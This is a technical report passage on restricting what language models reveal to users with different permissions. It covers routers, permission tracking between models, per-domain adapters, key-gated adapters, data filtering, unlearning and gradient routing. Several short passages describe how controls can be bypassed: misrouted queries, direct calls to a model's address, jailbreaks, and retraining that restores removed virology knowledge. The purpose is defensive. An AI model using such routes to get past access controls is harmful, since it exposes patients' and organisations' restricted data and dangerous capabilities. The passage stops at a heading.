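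Fine-tuning can narrow such a gap. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large model, with 120 billion parameters, for sales and customer service. This raised the share of 97 test tasks it completed from 79% to 87%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91%, about four more tasks than Koa.

*HealthAdminBench* (2026) is closer to the hospital's needs because it tests administrative work in healthcare. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only nine of 35 tasks (25.7%). A fine-tuned Qwen model completed more, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Its lead on the individual steps within the tasks was statistically significant.

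Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives newer and more favorable figures from customers. AT&T reports that its tuned model beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. Microsoft chose its examples to sell the service, so they show what a tuned model can do on a well-chosen task rather than what a typical customer should expect.

### A narrow task doesn't mean narrow access

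None of this evidence is about access control, and a model with a narrow task can still be a security problem. Suppose the hospital builds a small model that only summarises documents and trains it on both patient notes and invoices. The clerk is not allowed to read the notes, so she is not allowed to use the model either. To protect the notes, the hospital has to divide the training data by permission as well as the work by task.

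Belcak and colleagues' method for building small models can give a model a narrow task without restricting whose data it learns from. They would record what an agent's existing models receive and produce, collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, group them by task and fine-tune a small model on each group. Those records contain material from everyone who used the agent. Belcak and colleagues recognise that data could leak from one user's account to another's, and recommend removing personal and other sensitive details and paraphrasing internal documents. That reduces the risk but doesn't satisfy Microsoft's rule, because a paraphrased patient note can still reveal what happened to the patient. To comply, the hospital would have to sort the records by permission before fine-tuning.

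Training on no restricted data at all can sometimes avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues trained Koa only on public and artificial examples, including simulated customers and simulated replies from tools. The model learned how to look up a customer's record without learning any real customer's details. A hospital could let all its staff share a model like this and rely on the database to control which records each of them can fetch.

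### What a narrow model still knows

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject doesn't erase the rest of a model's knowledge. Training rewards better predictions on the new examples, and if those are all invoices, nothing in them specifically pushes the model to forget chemistry. The model may lose some other abilities by accident, but developers try to prevent that. Chen and colleagues report as a success that Koa kept its base model's general ability on public tests.

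This doesn't affect the hospital's confidential records, because a public base model was never trained on them, but it matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. If a company fine-tunes a broad model to answer questions about parcel deliveries, the resulting model may retain the base model's knowledge of virology, and a customer who gets past its instructions might be able to use that knowledge.

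*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) discusses giving users different models depending on what they are authorised to know. Wybitul rates this as highly robust against attack because the forbidden knowledge is absent from the model. To build a model without knowledge of virology, a developer would have to keep that knowledge out during pretraining, for example by filtering the training data, because later fine-tuning on another subject wouldn't remove it.

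### What the router must check

An organisation with several models needs a *router*, a program that sends each request to one of them. The router is often a small language model. Microsoft sells one for this kind of decision, Decision-1.1. It chooses quickly from a fixed set of answers and gives a confidence score, so an application can hand over uncertain cases (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*).

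A confidence score is useful for choosing the best model for a question, but it should not decide who is allowed to use that model. Suppose clerks send 10,000 questions a month and the router wrongly sends 1% of them to the doctors' model. If nothing else checks the user's permission, clerks get 100 answers a month from a model trained on the patient notes. A clerk could also try to trigger the mistake by making a question sound clinical.

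The permission check should therefore come first. Let *R<sub>u</sub>* be the documents that user *u* may read and *S<sub>M</sub>* the documents on which model *M* was trained. The models open to this user are those for which

*S<sub>M</sub>* ⊆ *R<sub>u</sub>*

An ordinary program can determine which models a user may use from the user's sign-in and the access control lists, without reading the question. The router then chooses among those models. If it chooses badly, the user gets a poor answer, but from a model they are allowed to use. Bhatt and colleagues likewise require an access check for each model when a system queries several.

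This program could come close to Anderson's idea of a reference monitor, because it is small enough to analyse and its decision doesn't depend on the wording of a request. But it must also check every access. If the doctors' model has its own network address and accepts requests from any program in the hospital, a clerk who finds the address can bypass the router.

The router may have learned restricted information. Belcak and colleagues suggest retraining it periodically on new data as usage changes. If that data includes doctors' questions about named patients, the router might learn to send anything about Anna Novak to a specialist cancer model, and a clerk who could see that choice would learn something about her. A router that serves everyone should learn only from material that everyone may see.

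### When one model's answer becomes another's input

Suppose the hospital does all this correctly, and the clerk uses a model trained only on the guideline and the invoices. To explain two extra nights on the Novak invoice, that model queries the doctors' model, receives the reply "postponed because of an infection", and includes it in its answer. The clerk has now learned something from the patient notes, even though her model satisfied the rule throughout.

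The rule covers what a model learned in training, but this information arrived through the input. Calls between models therefore need a permission check too, based on the permissions of the person who will read the final answer. If the software checks only whether the invoice model may call the doctors' model, it doesn't check whether the clerk may see the information. The same gap arises when the assistant queries a database under a shared account.

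One solution is to attach the required permissions to the text itself. Let *P*(*M*) be the permissions that model *M*'s training documents require and *P*(*X*) those that its input requires. Its output *Y* then requires

*P*(*Y*) = *P*(*M*) ∪ *P*(*X*)

Seeing the reply from the doctors' model requires permission to read the guideline, the trial data and the patient notes. When the invoice model takes in that reply, seeing its answer requires those three permissions and permission to read invoices. The clerk lacks two of the four, so the software withholds the answer.

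This is safe but can be very restrictive. As text passes from one model to the next, the permissions required to read it can increase but never decrease, so after a few steps an answer may require more permissions than any one person holds. Even if the doctors' model had replied only that the charge was correct, the software would have withheld the reply, because it can't determine which documents influenced those words. The hospital could have a doctor approve particular answers for release, or forbid the invoice model from calling the doctors' model. Systems that fetch restricted data for each user can track that data between agents more precisely.

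Information can also pass between models through stored data. If two agents share a folder of working notes, or a developer trains the invoice model on a log of its past conversations, a reply from the doctors' model can reappear long after the original exchange. The folder and the log need access control lists, as the original documents do.

### The cost of many models

The hospital needs separate models for the doctor, the researcher and the clerk if each person's model is to learn everything that person may read. It trains all three models on the guideline and two of them on the trial data. Whenever the guideline changes, the hospital has to retrain and test all three.

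With *n* security domains, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible combinations, which is 15 for four domains, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. An organisation needs only the combinations of access that its staff have, but a large company may still have hundreds. Wybitul calls separate models impractical for AI providers because they might have to train and maintain dozens of versions. A hospital that fine-tunes small models in a few hours each has much less work to do, and adapters reduce the work further by letting many versions share one base model.

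Administrators have a similar problem with roles. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) represents users and permissions as the same kind of graph, with bicliques as possible roles, and looks for the smallest number of roles needed. However, a person with two roles has both sets of permissions, whereas a person with access to two models can't automatically get an answer that combines what both have learned.

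A change in one person's permissions can also mean retraining a whole model. Suppose the doctors' model has learned from 50,000 patient notes, and the hospital then restricts one note to a single consultant because the patient is a member of staff. Under the rule, every other doctor must stop using the model until the hospital retrains it without that note. If the hospital had known beforehand, it could have left the note out with almost no extra work.

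Running the models costs money too. A large shared model can stay busy with all kinds of requests, but a specialised one may sit idle most of the day and then get too many at once. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the cost of the staff and equipment needed to run many models. They expect better scheduling software to help, but concede that the question is still open and depends on the case. According to Microsoft's admin guide, the preview of Copilot Tuning is limited to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, which would exclude small hospitals.

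An organisation that rents its models also depends on the provider to keep offering fine-tuning. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and existing active customers have until January 2027 to run their last training jobs. After that, if its guideline changed, a hospital with twenty models fine-tuned through OpenAI would have to rebuild them all with another provider or on open models it can run itself.

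Questions that span several models are harder to answer. To reduce retraining, the hospital might build one model for each domain and let the doctor use three of them. If she then asks whether the trial supports a higher dose for one patient, no single model was trained on both the trial data and the notes. She could get the patient's age and kidney function from the notes model and give them to the trial model, which works when the answer depends on a few facts. It wouldn't work if she asked which of the hospital's patients most resemble those who did badly in the trial, because the answer depends on patterns in both sets of records. She may then need a model trained on both, which the researcher couldn't use despite having supplied half the data.

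## Can each body of restricted data have its own adapter?

Using adapters is cheaper than giving the doctor, the researcher and the clerk separate models. The hospital keeps one public model unchanged and trains a small adapter on each of its four security domains. When the clerk signs in, the software attaches the guideline and invoice adapters and leaves out the other two.

### How an adapter changes a model

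Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, developers leave a matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> as it is and learn a correction to it:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* = *BA*

If *W*<sub>0</sub> has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The *rank* *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*, so *B* and *A* are long and thin. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an unrestricted correction would have about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536, which is 1/256 as many.

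Given an input *x*, this part of the model now computes

*h* = *W*<sub>0</sub>*x* + *BAx*

Training on the patient notes changes only the *B* and *A* of the notes adapter. If the software leaves out *BAx*, the result is exactly what it was before the hospital trained anything. The changes from different records still mix together inside an adapter, but those records all require the same permission.

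An ordinary program chooses the adapters based on the user's sign-in, before the model reads the question. Typing "I'm a doctor" changes the input *x* but doesn't attach another adapter.

### Choosing among the permitted adapters

Tiwari and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2023 with GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models. They treated each of 50 Reddit forums as a security domain in one test, and each of 79 code repositories in another. For every domain they trained an "expert", a small block of extra layers rather than a LoRA correction.

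A user may have access to dozens of experts, most of them irrelevant to the question, so the system activates only the best few. An ordinary mixture-of-experts router is trained on all the data, so forbidden data could influence which of the permitted experts it chooses. Tiwari and colleagues therefore use a public model to turn the user's text into a list of numbers. They compare this list with one for each permitted domain and pick the closest matches, giving a bonus to domains with more training data.

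A faster method sorts all the domains into clusters in advance. It recalculates the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains alone, but the forbidden ones have already influenced which domains share a cluster. By the strict definition, this is a small leak. The slower method avoids it and takes only about 0.16 seconds for 10,000 domains.

Tiwari and colleagues measured performance by *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of *T* tokens,

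perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. GPT-2 averaged 55.5 on the forums before fine-tuning and 29.8 after fine-tuning on all of them together. The experts cut perplexity by about 38% for users allowed to see every forum, compared with 48% for the unprotected model fine-tuned on all the forums. For users allowed to see only one forum, the cut was 11.5%, because that forum often had little to do with the text.

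In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) used LoRA and four newer models. They trained one adapter on each of 21 websites. They then gave a model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half, both with the right adapter available and with it forbidden. In a related test, they deleted the documents from the training data and retrained the adapter on what was left.

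| Model | Perplexity with access | After deletion and retraining | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 15.4 | 28.2 |

A perplexity near 2 means the model had largely memorised these documents. For Llama 2, most of the difference between access and no access disappears when the adapter was not trained on the document itself, even if it was trained on others from the same site. The figures without access may also exaggerate the effect of the restriction, because in those cases the software applied an adapter from another website, which could do worse than no adapter.

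Adapters have a practical advantage over whole models on the deletion test. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains only the notes adapter, and it could make this faster still by splitting the notes among several adapters. Fleshman and colleagues found that retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computing time of fine-tuning on the whole collection, and that splitting the data more finely hardly changed the total computing time for training.

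However, their selector doesn't meet Tiwari and colleagues' standard, because they fitted it to samples from every website, including those a given user may not see, and applied the user's permissions only afterwards. The text of the patient notes could therefore affect whether the clerk's question went to the guideline adapter or the invoice adapter.

### Permissioned LLMs

Jayaraman and colleagues defined the idea more formally. Let *S<sub>u</sub>* be the security domains that user *u* may access. A response is *relevant* to *S<sub>u</sub>* if the model produced it with the weights trained on those domains and weights that belong to no domain, such as the public model's. The access control is correct if every response to every user *u* is relevant to *S<sub>u</sub>*. Relevance depends on which weights the model used, so a relevant response can still be wrong or useless.

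They tried three ways of serving someone who may see several domains:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain and switches on all the permitted ones together, averaging their effects as the model runs.
- **Merge** also trains one adapter per domain, but then combines the adapters' weights into a single new adapter for each set of permissions that some user has.
- **Union** trains a new adapter from the start on the pooled data of each such set.

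For the hospital, Union would use three adapters, one each for the doctor, the researcher and the clerk. As with separate models, a change to the guideline would affect all three, although each adapter is much smaller than a model.

The amount of training needed grows quickly if people's permissions vary. Ten domains can be combined in 1,023 ways, and each domain appears in 512 of them. An organisation that trained an adapter for every combination would process each record 512 times as often as with one adapter per domain. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations.

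### Testing whether the right adapter is on

The separation should hold by design, but software has bugs, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit. The auditor signs in as one user and asks a question from that user's domain, then asks the same question as a user who shares no domain with the first. If the system works, the first answer should be better. At the hospital, the doctor and the clerk may both use the guideline, so an auditor would have to test the notes permission against the invoice permission instead of comparing the two users.

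The average difference is the *access advantage*. If *relv* scores how well a response reflects a domain's data, from 0 to 1, the system passes when

E[*relv*(*f*(*q*), *S<sub>u</sub>*) ⊖ *relv*(*f*(*q*), *S<sub>v</sub>*)] ≥ α

Here E is the average over questions *q* from *S<sub>u</sub>*, *S<sub>v</sub>* is a set of domains that doesn't overlap with *S<sub>u</sub>*, ⊖ is some way of taking a difference, and α is the pass mark.

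Jayaraman and colleagues measure this in two ways. The *Utility Gap Index* (UGI) is the difference in answer quality between the right adapter and a wrong one, averaged over pairs of domains. If the notes adapter correctly answers 70% of questions about the notes and the invoice adapter correctly answers 20% of them, the gap is 0.5.

The *Domain Distinguishability Index* (DDI) uses membership inference. With the notes adapter on, the auditor scores records from the notes and the invoices by how likely each seems to have been in the adapter's training data. One scoring method measures how much better the model predicts a record with the adapter than without it. The index is usually the probability that a random record from the active domain scores higher than a random record from the other, averaged over all pairs of domains. An index of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

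They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five collections of text. WMDP and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have three domains each. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has ten, and RCV1, an archive of Reuters news, has four. They divided PubMedQA into ten clusters of similar articles. The table gives the UGI for exact accuracy when a user has access to two domains:

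| Data | Llama: Activate | Llama: Merge | Llama: Union | Mistral: Activate | Mistral: Merge | Mistral: Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Union did best throughout. On SimpleQA, it kept its advantage beyond four domains, while Activate broke down beyond two and Merge declined more gradually. The DDI was much higher than the UGI. With one active domain, the best scoring methods gave a DDI of at least 0.98 on every collection, and with two, even Merge usually scored above 0.9.

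These gaps mostly reflect recall of the training questions. With one adapter per domain, Llama correctly answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions it had trained on but only 2% of new ones, so a gap of about 0.5 could not have come from new questions. With one shared adapter and no access control, it answered 17% of the new ones. On new WMDP questions, Llama scored 60% with the shared adapter and 49% with separate ones, while Mistral scored 60% and 58%. Separate adapters can therefore reduce accuracy for authorised users, especially when each domain has little data. Jayaraman and colleagues expect this loss to shrink with more data, but they ran each setting only once.

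### Good separation or poor privacy?

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, applied the DDI to their own adapters and got an average of 0.65 on three SimpleQA domains. They concluded that the adapters do not guarantee privacy, because the score was above chance. Jayaraman and colleagues would instead consider 0.65 too low, because they want the score to be as close to 1 as possible.

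The disagreement comes from different ideas of who is running the test. Jayaraman and colleagues assume an auditor who is allowed to sign in as anybody and wants to know whether the switch works, so a high score means that the notes adapter has clearly learned the notes and that the software turned it on. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to know whose records the hospital used. An adapter that had learned nothing would get a perfect privacy score but be useless to the doctor.

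For access control, the auditor's interpretation is better. The software never activates the notes adapter for the clerk, so she can't run the test on it. The doctor can, but the definition of a security domain means she may already read every note in the training data, so the test reveals nothing she couldn't look up. The privacy warning matters if the hospital lets people use an adapter without letting them read the records behind it, or if someone steals the adapter file.

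An average close to 0.5 is good evidence that the permissions have no effect. If the model ignores them, every record keeps the same familiarity score whichever domain is active. If the notes score higher than the invoices 90% of the time, the invoices score higher than the notes 10% of the time, and the two directions average 0.5. This pattern appeared when Jayaraman and colleagues tried and failed to control access with a prefix in the prompt. On SimpleQA, one scoring method averaged 0.50 for Llama, with a standard deviation of 0.43 between pairs. Some pairs looked almost perfectly separated only because one subject was easier to predict than the other. An auditor who tested one pair in one direction could easily have passed a system with no working access control.

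A high average does not rule out a leak. Ten domains make 90 ordered pairs, so if one pair scored 0.5 and the other 89 scored 1, the average would be 0.994. The index also would not show that a secretary had filed a patient note among the invoices. The invoice adapter would learn the note and the clerk could ask about it, but the index could stay high because the invoices and the notes as a whole would still be easy to tell apart.

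The UGI has a different problem, because a small gap can mean either that the permissions failed or merely that the domains overlap in content. On PubMedQA, it stayed near zero even though the DDI showed that the software had switched adapters correctly. The clusters were so alike that a wrong adapter answered about as well as the right one. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that users who could see most of the other forums benefited nearly as much as those who could also see the forum the text came from.

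A large gap can also mislead, because the UGI doesn't show which answer was better. If an administrator swapped the labels on the notes adapter and the invoice adapter, the clerk would get the notes, but the gap would stay the same size. The DDI would reveal this mistake, because the score for that pair would fall towards 0.

Neither measure directly tests whether forbidden data affects the clerk's answers. To test this, the hospital could set up a second server with only the guideline and invoice adapters installed. It would send both servers the same questions with the clerk's permissions and the same random numbers, then compare the probabilities for every token. If the notes adapter has no effect, the probabilities should be identical, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. This test would find a software fault that the averages might hide, but it would still miss the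 misfiled note.

### Why combined adapters interfere

The doctor needs three domains at once, and this approach works worst when adapters are combined. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged two adapters on Gemma, perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588, and with three it reached 1,456. The other models degraded much less, but all did worse with combined adapters than with one.

A common explanation is that the adapters' corrections overlap, so that each partly overwrites the other. Researchers measure the overlap with *cosine similarity*,

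cos(Δ*W*<sub>1</sub>, Δ*W*<sub>2</sub>) = ⟨Δ*W*<sub>1</sub>, Δ*W*<sub>2</sub>⟩ / (‖Δ*W*<sub>1</sub>‖ ‖Δ*W*<sub>2</sub>‖)

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line adjusts for size. The result is 1 for corrections that point the same way and 0 for corrections at right angles. If overlap were the problem, a method of combining adapters that took account of their directions should help.

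Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the weights explains interference between adapters. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the direction of a correction separately from its size, and compared a plain average of the corrections with a method that averages directions and sizes separately. On Llama with two SimpleQA domains, the model answered 0.53% of questions correctly with either method. The two methods also scored almost the same with three domains and on Mistral. The researchers conclude that the geometry of the weights does not explain the interference, and suggest that the adapters interfere with each other in the model's later, nonlinear processing.

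The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Llama with no domain adapter answered about 0.66% of questions in a related test, so neither merging method had preserved any measurable benefit, and their equal scores are little evidence of which handles interference better. The paper's explanation for the tie is also doubtful. It describes the corrections as "nearly collinear", but their average cosine similarity was about 0.15, which is an angle of roughly 81 degrees. The result could also have simpler causes. Averaging two corrections halves the strength of each, and compressing the average back to the original rank discards part of it.

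The suggestion about nonlinear processing is still plausible, and a small example shows how one adapter could cancel another's effect. Suppose one unit in the model adds two inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs are 1, and the base weights give a total of −1, so the output is 0. The trial adapter adds 2 to the first weight, which makes the total 1 and the output 1. The notes adapter subtracts 3 from the second weight. The two corrections are at right angles because they change different weights, but with both attached the total is −2 and the output is 0 again, so the trial adapter no longer affects the output.

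Tiwari and colleagues largely avoid the problem by combining the experts' predictions instead of their weights. Each expert runs separately and gives its own probabilities for the next token. The software then weights expert *j* by how well it predicted the text so far:

*w*<sub>j</sub> = *P*(text so far | *j*) / Σ<sub>i</sub> *P*(text so far | *i*)

If the notes expert gives the text four times the probability that the trial expert does, its prediction counts for 80% and the trial expert's for 20%. On the Reddit data, combining predictions this way cut perplexity by up to 38%, compared with 29% for merging the weights. Running three experts for every answer took three times the computing, but running them in parallel on three graphics processors added at most 1.9% to the time.

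Mixing predictions doesn't teach the model how two domains relate. To answer questions that depend on patterns across both, the doctor still needs an adapter trained on both sets of records, as in Union.

### Keys that select an adapter

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, put part of the permission check inside the model. They train a "revealing" adapter on the original records and a "defended" adapter on a copy with personal details removed by software. An authorised request begins with a secret key, which the model processes as one special token. A small neural network, the *gate*, takes the model's activations at that token as input and selects an adapter. The software then removes the key and runs the request with that adapter. If the key is wrong or missing, the gate should select the defended adapter.

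A jailbreak later in the prompt can't change the choice, because this kind of model processes text from left to right and its activations at the first token don't depend on anything that comes after it. SudoLM, by contrast, processes the key and the question together with one set of weights. Because the gate depends on a single token, a developer can also test it with every token in the vocabulary, which nobody could do with every possible prompt.

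The gate chose correctly in all the reported tests. In one test, an attacker tried to pick which of 50 candidate names filled a gap in a European Court of Human Rights case. Qwen3-8B picked the right name 52.6% of the time with the correct key and 7.5% without it. In another test, three collections each had their own key, and a valid key for one gave no useful access to the others.

Users without a key still get an adapter trained on the restricted documents, even if the names were left out of its training data. On Llama 3.2 1B, a membership test scored 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it, where 0.5 is chance. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained the defended adapter with differential privacy, the score without the key fell to 0.50. The hospital could avoid the problem by giving people without a key the public model with no adapter, but they would lose whatever useful knowledge the cleaned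 records contain.

Anyone who steals a key can use it until an administrator revokes it. Replacing the key requires a small update to the gate but no retraining of the adapters, which is an improvement on SudoLM. Still, a program that looks up the signed-in user in a table could select adapters without a neural network and would be easier to verify.

*AC-LoRA* (2025), a design for company chatbots, stores each adapter with numerical representations of the documents it was trained on. When a user asks a question, the software searches the documents that user may see for similar ones and retrieves the adapters trained on them. If it retrieves several, it combines their responses and gives more weight to adapters whose documents are closest to the question. The design has no trained gate. It is close to Tiwari and colleagues' method, with LoRA adapters as the experts.

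### What the separation guarantees

With several adapters attached to a matrix, the calculation for user *u* is, in its simplest form,

*h* = *W*<sub>0</sub>*x* + Σ<sub>i∈S<sub>u</sub></sub> *B*<sub>i</sub>*A*<sub>i</sub>*x*

The clerk's sum does not include the patient-notes adapter, so that adapter cannot affect her answers and the arrangement satisfies non-interference. Jayaraman and colleagues prove this with essentially the same argument, assuming that the surrounding system correctly identifies each user's domains and that nobody can tamper with the result.

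As with separate models, the server must check the user's permissions on every request. Everything else that affects the clerk's answer must also respect her permissions, including the selector and any adapter that all users share.

The training data must also be labelled correctly, which is sometimes hard. A letter to an insurer may contain both a bill and a diagnosis. If the hospital files it with the invoices, the clerk's adapter learns the diagnosis. The safe choice is a new domain for people with both permissions, but nobody in this hospital has both. Bhatt and colleagues' example of a million documents with 500 distinct access lists would need 500 adapters, and some employees would need many of them at once. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their designs don't scale well beyond a handful of domains and don't handle deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

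The base model must not have learned the restricted data either, because every user's output depends on *W*<sub>0</sub>. As with narrow models, this is mainly a problem for dangerous capabilities. In the WMDP experiments, the adapters control access only to what fine-tuning added.

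## Can a capability be confined to a removable part of the model?

Adapters can't hold back what the base model learned in pretraining, which usually includes a good deal of virology.

An AI company might want vaccine researchers to have a model that is good at virology and everyone else to have one that isn't. A *capability profile* is the set of capabilities that one version of a model should have. The company needs two profiles, or many more if it also wants to control cybersecurity and nuclear physics separately. To make a version without virology, it could leave virology out of the training data, try to erase it from the finished model, or train the model so that its knowledge of virology is concentrated in a part the company can switch off.

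### Leaving the text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a dataset, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. A pretraining dataset holds hundreds of millions of documents, so most got only a quick check for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% passed. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

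The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

But a coarse filter also discards useful text. One of the classifiers in that study caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing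 power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

Developers of biological sequence models already depend on filtering training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

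The drawback for access control is cost. A filtered model has one profile, so a company that wants five profiles must pretrain five models.

### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. One common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that its activations shift in a random direction on hazardous text and stay nearly unchanged on other text. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, but the knowledge may survive in weights that the method did not change.

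In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing in advance which weights would hold the knowledge. They trained models on the details of invented people, divided into groups, and training on each group could change only that group's own small, randomly chosen set of weights. They then applied three unlearning methods and measured how accurately each method's changes targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three scored above 0.515, while a method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915.

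After more training on other people's details, models treated with two of the three methods output many of the supposedly erased email addresses. Models treated with the third, SimNPO, output some, but fewer. SimNPO did as well as the informed method on phone and licence numbers, so the knowledge doesn't always come back when a method misses the right weights. Still, Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to particular weights from the start.

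### Controlling which weights learn from which text

That idea goes back to Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. *Gradient routing* uses a label on each training text to decide which weights it may move. The simplest version changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η(*m* ⊙ *g*)

where *g* is again the direction in which the error grows fastest, *m* is a list of zeros and ones that depends on the label, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a virology paper would move four weights by (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and the developer has reserved the last two for virology. The mask (0, 0, 1, 1) reduces the change to (0, 0, 0.1, 0.4). After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

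Gradient routing partly makes up for virology that the developer's labels miss, which is an advantage over the seemingly simpler option of discarding the labelled text. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which only one number in its activations could learn from the word "California". That number also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles, though they had not routed those words. They call this *absorption*. Once a part of the network has specialised in a subject, it helps to predict related text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

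Their own test on virology was rough, and it moved the capability into the reserved part, but not cleanly. They routed just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved part at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two virology documents, the *loss* (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) was 0.18 higher than before on virology and 0.03 higher on web text.

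Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method as *selective gradient masking*. They divide the weights into a small removable part and a large permanent part, and apply three rules:

- Text labelled as belonging to the restricted subject runs through the whole model but changes only the removable part.
- Text labelled as harmless runs with the removable part switched off, so the permanent part learns to work alone.
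- Unlabelled text runs through everything and may change everything.

Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 350 steps of further training, the same number as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 50. The researchers' method slowed general learning by about 5–6%.

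In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, under 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it.

### GRAM: one module for each subject

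A model with one removable part gives a company two profiles, one with the part and one without it. In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues) extended the approach to several subjects with a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP that processes every token separately. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and places small extra blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. If the layer receives *h*<sub>in</sub>, it produces

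*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub> *E*<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, the other *E*<sub>i</sub> are the modules, and each *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in that order, a vaccine researcher's setting would be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the layer would sum the outputs of the core and the virology module. Someone with no special permission would get (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

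During training, the label on each batch determines what runs and what changes:

| Batch | Parts that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | core, sometimes with one random module | all shared weights, and the module if it ran |
| Virology | core and virology module | the virology module always, the shared weights only some of the time |
| Unlabelled text | core and all modules | all of them |

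The shared weights are the core and everything else outside the modules. Developers choose how often the restricted text may change these weights, and in the main experiment it was half the time. Allowing this more often makes the model better at everything, including the subjects it should lose. Occasionally turning on a random module in the general batches trains the core to work equally well whichever modules are on.

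The software sets the switches according to each user's permissions, as it would choose adapters. If the company publishes the model's weights, it deletes the restricted modules first.

GRAM does not satisfy non-interference, though. Half of the virology batches change weights that every user's answers depend on. Even if the developer set that share to zero, a random module would still sometimes run on general text and affect how the core changed. The case for GRAM therefore depends on measurements.

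### The compute ratio

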